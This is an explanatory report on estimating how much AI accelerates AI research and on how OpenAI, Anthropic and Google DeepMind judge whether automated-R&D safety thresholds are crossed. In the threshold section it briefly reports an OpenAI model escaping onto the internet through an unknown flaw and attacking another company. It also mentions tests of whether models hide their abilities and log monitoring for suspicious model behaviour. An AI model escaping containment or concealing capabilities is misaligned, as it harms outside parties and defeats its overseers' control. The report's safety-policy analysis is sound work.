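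The designers also choose the score in advance. Tan and colleagues found that 69 percent of 45 self-improving systems had a target that a machine could check, such as passing a set of software tests. Qualities such as good judgement have no easy, reliable score, so a loop that works well on coding tests might stall, or improve the wrong thing, when the goal is a better model overall.

Whole models are also much harder to test this way. To run a swap test, a company would have an old model and a new one each help build a successor, with the same staff, chips and starting knowledge. But the staff can't forget what they learned in the first attempt, and each attempt could take months.

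A plateau in a small system may not carry over to a larger one either. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent's score rose from 50 to 59.5 percent without any further rewriting. The first agent scored only 19 percent with the same model, so the rewritten code raised the score even more with a better model.

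## Estimating the gain from one model generation to the next

An AI company can't restart its research from an identical point, as an experimenter can with a small self-modifying program. Estimates of how much each model speeds up development of the next therefore rely on company records, staff surveys and trends in test scores.

Let $U_1$ be researchers' output with the old model divided by what it would be without AI, and let $U_2$ be the same ratio for the new model. The new model's contribution is $U_2/U_1$. If researchers get four times as much done with either model as they would without AI, the new model has added nothing. Most published figures compare output with one recent model to output without AI, so they are evidence only about $U_2$.

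### How much code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. This share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, because engineers still have to direct and review it.

The volume of code is somewhat more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it saved no one's time. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic would probably never have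 assigned a person to the job.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated what eight times as much code means for research. If researchers spend a fraction $\beta$ of their time coding and AI multiplies their code output by $M$, a standard economic model puts the gain in their total output at

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With half of their time spent coding, this gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. The figure falls to around 2 if AI uses nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same function and speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

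The same formula gives a rough figure for successive models. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter, when they had Claude Mythos Preview. Taking square roots gives research gains of about 1.6 and 2.4 times, a rise of about half between the two quarters. Mythos Preview may account for much of that rise, but engineers were also learning to manage agents, and the newer model may have written longer code.

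OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) contains similar records of activity. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company notes that its available computing had also grown significantly. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This ratio measures time worked, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends eight hours finding a better training method.

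### What faster coding does to the whole project

Suppose coding takes up 30 percent of research time and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. If $f$ is the fraction of time that speeds up and $s$ is how many times faster it becomes, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} = \frac{1}{0.7 + 0.03} \approx 1.37$$

If coding takes 30 percent of a project's time, even instantaneous coding would speed up the project only 1.43 times, a limit given by Amdahl's law. The next model would therefore contribute very little through coding alone. Making coding 20 times faster instead of ten would raise the project's speedup from 1.37 to 1.40, a gain of 2 percent.

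Anthropic has already hit one such bottleneck because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. But companies can relieve bottlenecks. Anthropic, for example, has introduced an automated reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs.

The calculation assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa points out that this can't fully hold at Anthropic, where researchers' code output rose eightfold. If coding took half of their time and they needed code in fixed proportion to their other work, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled that output. Either researchers have replaced other work with code, for example by trying more variants instead of reasoning about which will work, or much of the extra code is worth little. Counting lines can't distinguish these possibilities.

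Because experiments need chips, Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup is roughly $U^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $U$ is the gain in researchers' output and $K$ is the growth in computing. If computing stays fixed, multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 makes research and development about 1.8 times as fast.

### What researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating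 such effects.

Respondents may also interpret "four times" differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. A November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives the median answers as 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing. Giving up 40 percent of headcount implies that the agents are worth at least a 1.67-fold increase in the remaining staff, which is a speedup of about 32 percent by Greenblatt's formula. Giving up 30 percent of computing implies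 a speedup of only about 17 percent. The two answers may differ because a team can do without its least productive members, or because the formula gives labour too much weight.

The table applies the formula to several estimates, with computing held fixed.

| Basis of the estimate | Researchers' output compared with no AI | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck example, coding at 30 percent of time | 1.37 | 1.2 |
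| Headcount that OpenAI's researchers would trade | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate from code volume | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

In April Anthropic put its overall speedup from AI "well short of" a doubling, which is hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain its staff had reported the month before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains are not the same as gains for the company.

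### Randomised trials with developers

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known check on self-reports. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, usually Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to speed them up by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had sped them up by 20 percent.

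The measured slowdown is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but the gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is still a good reason to discount surveys. The developers thought AI had cut their time by a fifth when it had added almost a fifth, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the fourfold estimate at Anthropic by 1.5 would leave about 2.7, but nobody knows whether the same factor applies to people with far better tools and more practice using them.

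METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists data from a follow-up under its work on AI research acceleration. The follow-up had a selection problem, because developers had come to rely on AI and some did not want to submit tasks that the coin toss might require them to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then cuts total working time by 25 percent. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show a cut of only 17 percent. Developers may withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful. Kwa reports that their preference for working with AI eventually made a randomised trial impossible.

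### Tasks completed and work led

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they completed without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends half an hour briefing the agent and checking its work. If the researcher has to do the whole task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average task takes 2.8 hours at a success rate of 23 percent and 2.1 hours at 46 percent. On these tasks, researchers would work about a third faster in October than in March.

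OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. In its breakdown by task type, agents succeeded on 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If staff delegated only these two types of task, and monitoring grew from 20 to 60 percent of requests, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 57 percent with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI could remove this effect by publishing the success rate for each type of task in both months and averaging the rates with the same weights for both months.

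Someone also has to decide what counts as success. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic used another copy of Claude as the judge when it estimated that Claude Code succeeded on 76 percent of its staff's most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work that seems finished can still contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

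Anthropic also estimated in August that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research and development. If people would otherwise have done all of that work and now spend no time on it, they have 74 percent of their old workload left, and research and development can proceed about 1.35 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people still supervise the work, or if some of it was not worth doing before. It could also be larger, because Claude may speed up the other 74 percent as an assistant.

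### Fixed tests of research ability

A fixed test keeps the mix of tasks the same across model generations. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup.

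This is strong evidence that the newer model is better at optimising code. Anthropic cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was. METR's NanoGPT task shows how much the starting code matters. The task comes from a contest in which volunteers made 82 improvements that cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started its agents from the 78th version. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while two older models made no real progress. A leading company's training code is probably more like the 78th version than the first, because engineers have presumably spent years optimising it.

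Other tests measure judgement, which remains a bottleneck when coding gets faster. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test therefore shows improvement between models but doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers.

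TasteVal is a good candidate for tracking how well successive models design experiments, because its models and experts direct the same coding agent. But the testers choose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test how well a model would choose them. At a company, that choice may matter more than the design of any one experiment.

In a longer test, Anthropic had agents research how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. However, the agents used 800 hours of agent time, compared with about a week for the two researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

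### Whether the models themselves improve faster

All of this evidence concerns the research process. If AI is speeding up research, the models should also improve faster, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides a record of this. It gives the pretraining loss of successive base models on OpenAI's own code. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing major mathematical results had about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

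Most of the improvement in loss since GPT-4 is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a renewed fall in loss starting with GPT-5.3. METR's analysis of the record also found a faster fall in 2026. But models became far more useful between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, largely because companies trained them to reason before answering, and the loss reflects almost none of that kind of progress.

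Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern about the chart's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 did will have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. That would hide real progress before 2026 and make the later fall stand out more than it should.

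OpenAI attributes the acceleration, if it is real, mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. Staff interviews support this. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they identified for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one of them credited OpenAI's Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

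OpenAI's benchmark scores show a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17 percent higher, though the two cover different periods.

Index scores at Anthropic have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but described that share as very uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. With the same 80 percent share, AI would then have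 made progress about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

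The recent acceleration at Anthropic is similar in size to an earlier one, which happened when AI was doing much less of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration this large.

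METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. But computing power, staff and ideas all grow alongside the models. By Greenblatt's formula, tripling a company's computing power in a year multiplies its research effort by about 1.6, even if AI contributes nothing. If, with each generation, computing power triples, staff grows by 30 percent and AI's help grows by 20 percent, the three rise in fixed proportion to one another on a logarithmic scale. No statistical method could then separate their effects using the models' scores alone, however many generations were measured.

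Generations also overlap. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September, and a third in September or October. Researchers had hardly any time to use the first before the company trained the second, so much of the first model's effect would appear in the third or later. Some effects take longer, because researchers may test an idea at small scale for months before including it in a large training run. Interruptions also make the timing harder to interpret, such as when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July after a security incident. That pause could have delayed the next model regardless of how much AI had helped.

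No leading laboratory is developing models without AI, so there is no baseline for measuring how much AI speeds up the work. After METR published its report on Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). He had access to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the report when he wrote this.

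### A trial with matched teams

A company could learn more from a randomised trial in which everyone keeps using AI. The company would pair teams with similar past results and projects, then randomly choose one team in each pair to get the new model while the other keeps the old one. Both teams would have the same number of chips for experiments and the same budget for running agents. After eight weeks, reviewers who didn't know which model each team had used would measure how much the team's changes reduced the computing needed to train a standard small model to a fixed score.

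This would estimate $U_2/U_1$ directly, at least for that kind of work. Researchers would also have less reason to withhold projects than METR's developers did, because nobody would have to work without AI.

The number of teams needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose luck alone often makes one team in a pair do 50 percent better than the other (a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm of the ratio). The company would then need about eight pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 50 percent. It would need about 64 pairs, or 128 teams, to have the same chance of detecting a gain of 15 percent.

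The gain is easier to detect when the models compared are further apart. METR's loose threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is a 15 percent gain in research output per point on the Epoch index, and its estimate from past models is 9 percent per point. Over five points, the threshold rate compounds to a doubling of research output and the estimated rate to a gain of 54 percent. About 18 pairs would be enough to distinguish the two.

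The teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves. If a team with the new model finds a better training method and shares it, the teams with the old model improve too, and the measured gain shrinks. Holding back useful discoveries for eight weeks would hurt a company in a close race. Such a short trial would also favour quick improvements to code over ideas that take months to develop, and researchers might need several weeks to learn what the new model does well.

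Giving both teams equal computing power makes the comparison fair but may not reflect what happens when the whole company switches models. A better model might be most valuable to a team that can run more experiments, which the trial would not allow. But if every team wanted to run more experiments at once, they would have to queue for the same chips.

Improvements on a small model may also fail to carry over to a large one. To check, the company could train two larger models, one with the combined changes from all the teams that had the new model and one with those from all the teams that had the old model. Comparing the two would show how much the new model had contributed to a possible successor, but the company would have to pay for both training runs.

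## Deciding whether an AI research threshold has been crossed

AI companies have to decide when to add safeguards against fast, automated AI research, and they can't wait for a precise measurement of its speed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are safety policies that set thresholds for this decision.

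### What the three policies measure

| Threshold | What has to happen | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | every OpenAI researcher gains the equivalent of a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | the same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | a "superhuman research-scientist agent" exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time, for several months | the pace of 2024 |
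| Anthropic, substitution | models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Anthropic's research staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate, plausibly in large part because of automation | the rate it would expect, and the fastest it has seen, without significant help from AI |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at similar cost | that team |
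| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice as fast | 2020–2024 |

Anthropic's version took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025.

If AI tripled the pace of a company's progress, the company would cross Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's acceleration thresholds but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold speedup. Whether a company crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry sped up by 90 percent in April 2024. If the pace was 1 before then and 1.9 afterwards, the average for 2020–2024 was about 1.14. A company that now moved at 2.3 would have doubled that average but would be only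 21 percent faster than the 1.9 pace. If the 1.9 pace lasted for at least three model generations without much help from AI, it would become the baseline under Anthropic's rule, and the company would have to reach 3.8 to double it.

All three companies judge their own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Google DeepMind uses internal governance councils. Anthropic's policy also requires a public outside review if a model crosses the threshold and the published risk report leaves out important evidence.

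*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies, rather than OpenAI, should decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biology, hacking and whether it hid its abilities, but none tested self-improvement. The essay also notes that OpenAI never defines "superhuman research-scientist". Claude Mythos Preview already optimises some training code far better than a skilled researcher does in a day, so a tester would need to know how much of a scientist's job the phrase covers.

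### How the wording changed

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy no longer has an entry-level threshold, though it suggests that a threshold that is earlier or easier to measure might be sensible.

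When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it also dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But it warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

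The rewritten policy defined dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers told Anthropic that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace at which models improve. If computing and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would give a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of doubling the pace. By Greenblatt's formula, with computing fixed, their output would have to rise about 3.5-fold.

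Google DeepMind changed its threshold in a different direction. The February 2025 version covered models that could greatly accelerate progress as well as those that had done so, and it compared progress with unspecified "historical rates". The September version uses 2020–2024 as the baseline and covers only acceleration that has already happened. Google DeepMind said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest controls. Under this wording, the company can't treat the threshold as crossed based on a forecast, whereas Anthropic can.

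### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* supports the model's release but argues that the process behind it was "breaking down".

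Outsiders could check little of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's risk report from that month relied substantially on non-public material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Mythos Preview was a harder case in April because its benchmark scores rose clearly above Anthropic's earlier trend. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and confidently credited it to human research. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic calling these interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". The interviews could only cover help from older models, so they couldn't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work.

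In July, Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 judges it no more capable overall than Fable 5. If a stronger model has not crossed a threshold, a weaker one presumably hasn't either, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over. The two models were also very close. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Fable 5 scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Thezvi also complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that judgement had replaced them.

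Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period to 15 July, kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". But ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. One test that had not saturated measured how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for an unreleased model. These scores can't show how close any of the models was to replacing the researchers unless someone has worked out what score a replacement would get.

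That left the trend in overall capability, which Anthropic said had accelerated by "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

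The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, estimates that capabilities were growing at 1.88 times the baseline rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times to see how much the estimate varied, 32 of the refits gave at least twice the baseline rate. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

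A day later, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, whereas the filing relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores measure research that has already happened. If the pace had doubled, waiting six months for confirmation would allow a year's worth of progress at the old rate.

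But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them. Anthropic had said in its October filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened.

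thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as crossing the threshold, because an interval that extends to 2.28 can't exclude a doubling. That is correct, but an interval that starts at 1.62 can't establish a doubling either. The policy doesn't specify how likely a doubling has to be before Anthropic "observes" it. With a required probability of 25 percent, the refits would suggest that Mythos 5.2 had crossed, and with 50 percent that it hadn't. The policy is more explicit about the cause, since it only has to be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

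### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

To rule a capability out, testers choose a task that any system with the capability could do and show that the model can't do it, even with good prompts and tools. For example, a model that can't fix a simple bug can't replace a research team. To show that the capability is present, testers need the model to do the work in question or something close enough to it, since a model could fix a simple bug and still be far from able to replace a research team.

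Ruling out a capability gets harder as models improve, because they start to pass the easy tests. Once a model passes all of them, testers no longer have evidence that it lacks the capability, though passing isn't evidence that it has it. They can write harder tests, but one that resembles months of a research team's work is slow and expensive to run. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and judged only that it was "unlikely" to be able to fully automate research at Anthropic.

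OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability might meet the company's Critical threshold. Another OpenAI statement before the launch used the phrase "cannot rule out". In September, OpenAI's launch announcement stated that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but this could not settle whether it met the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. Experts who ran Astra without its safeguards provided better evidence. They found that it could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in well-protected browsers, and that it could gain extra privileges on well-protected operating systems.

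Even a real attack may not show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In July, after an OpenAI model had used an unknown flaw to escape onto the internet and attack another company, OpenAI was still treating GPT-5.6 as High, the level below Critical. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". One possible explanation in the article is that the threshold requires a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

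### How much one test result can show

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. Its test flags 80 percent of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have crossed, and the test would flag 160 of them. It would also flag 80 of the 800 that hadn't. The chance that a flagged model has really crossed is therefore

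$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{160}{240} \approx 67\%$$

The test would leave 760 models unflagged, and 40 of those would have crossed the threshold, so a negative result lowers the chance from 20 to about 5 percent. A positive result from a second test would raise the chance from 67 to 94 percent if the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use similar tasks, they are likely to produce the same errors, and the second result would raise the chance by much less.

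If the test has saturated, so that it flags 99 percent of the models that have crossed the threshold and 90 percent of those that haven't, a positive result raises the chance only from 20 to 22 percent. A negative result would lower it to about 2 percent, but only 82 of the 1,000 models would get one. For the other 918, the company has to rely on staff surveys, trends and judgement, and nobody knows how often those are wrong.

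### How the cost of each error moves the pass mark

A 67 percent chance may or may not be enough to act on. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, in which the model has crossed and the company does nothing, and let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm. If acting in time prevents the whole cost of a miss, the company should act when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the company should act when the probability that the system has crossed the threshold is above 50 percent. If a miss is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 9 percent, and the result of the original test decides whether the company should act. If a miss is 30 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 3 percent, and the company should act whether the result is positive or negative.

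The same reasoning applies to setting the pass mark on a test with a continuous score. Suppose models that haven't crossed the threshold average 50 points and models that have crossed it average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. Suppose also that the chance that a model has crossed, before testing, is again 20 percent.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Score at which to act | Crossed models that the test misses | Other models that it flags |
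|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67 | 38% | 5% |
| 10 times | 55 | 7% | 29% |
| 100 times | 44 | 0.5% | 73% |

The best pass mark moves by 23 points even though the test and the models stay the same. Two people who agree on all the evidence about Mythos 5.2 could therefore disagree about whether to treat it as having crossed the threshold.

A company also bears most of the losses from a false alarm, such as a delayed product, while much of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. If the company counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too high. This is a strong argument for letting someone else set it. The argument also applies to OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, under which OpenAI alone could declare AGI and stood to gain by doing so.

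A less burdensome response also lowers the bar for declaring that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's plans at its threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing its own safeguards more aggressively. These measures would be useful even if Anthropic declared the threshold crossed a few months early. A compulsory pause would be far more disruptive, and a company facing one would have a stronger motive to find that its model fell just short. But a threshold that triggers only light measures may also protect people less when a model really has crossed it. Anthropic does commit that, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

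### Training compute as a substitute

Some laws avoid these judgements by setting thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

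A developer can estimate the total number of training operations before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the training time in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, would perform about $10^{26}$ operations if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days. Nobody has to choose tasks or recruit people for comparison, and the measure has no maximum score for a model to reach.

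But compute is only an input, and the same amount produces more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer can match this year's $10^{26}$-operation model with about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations next year and $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ the year after. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, $10^{25}$ operations will be enough next year. More and more capable models will therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold unless lawmakers keep lowering it.

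Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on the $10^{26}$ threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's new models, and might not have noticed if it also relied on outside estimates.

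Training compute also doesn't measure how a company uses a model after training. Ten thousand copies working on research could speed up AI development far more than ten copies, even though the training compute is the same. Training compute is better for choosing which models to test, using a low threshold, than for judging what they can do.

A limit on the pace of progress would also need a measure of capability. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A cap on compute would leave progress in algorithms unrestricted. A cap on index scores would cover gains from both compute and algorithms, but regulators would have to fix the benchmarks in advance and allow for measurement error. Suppose the cap were 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities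 Index and each score had a typical error of 2 points. The cap would allow a gain of 2.3 points over eight weeks, which is less than the typical error of 2.8 points in the difference between two scores. Regulators could instead measure gains over a full year, but by then a company moving at twice the permitted pace would be 15 points over the cap.
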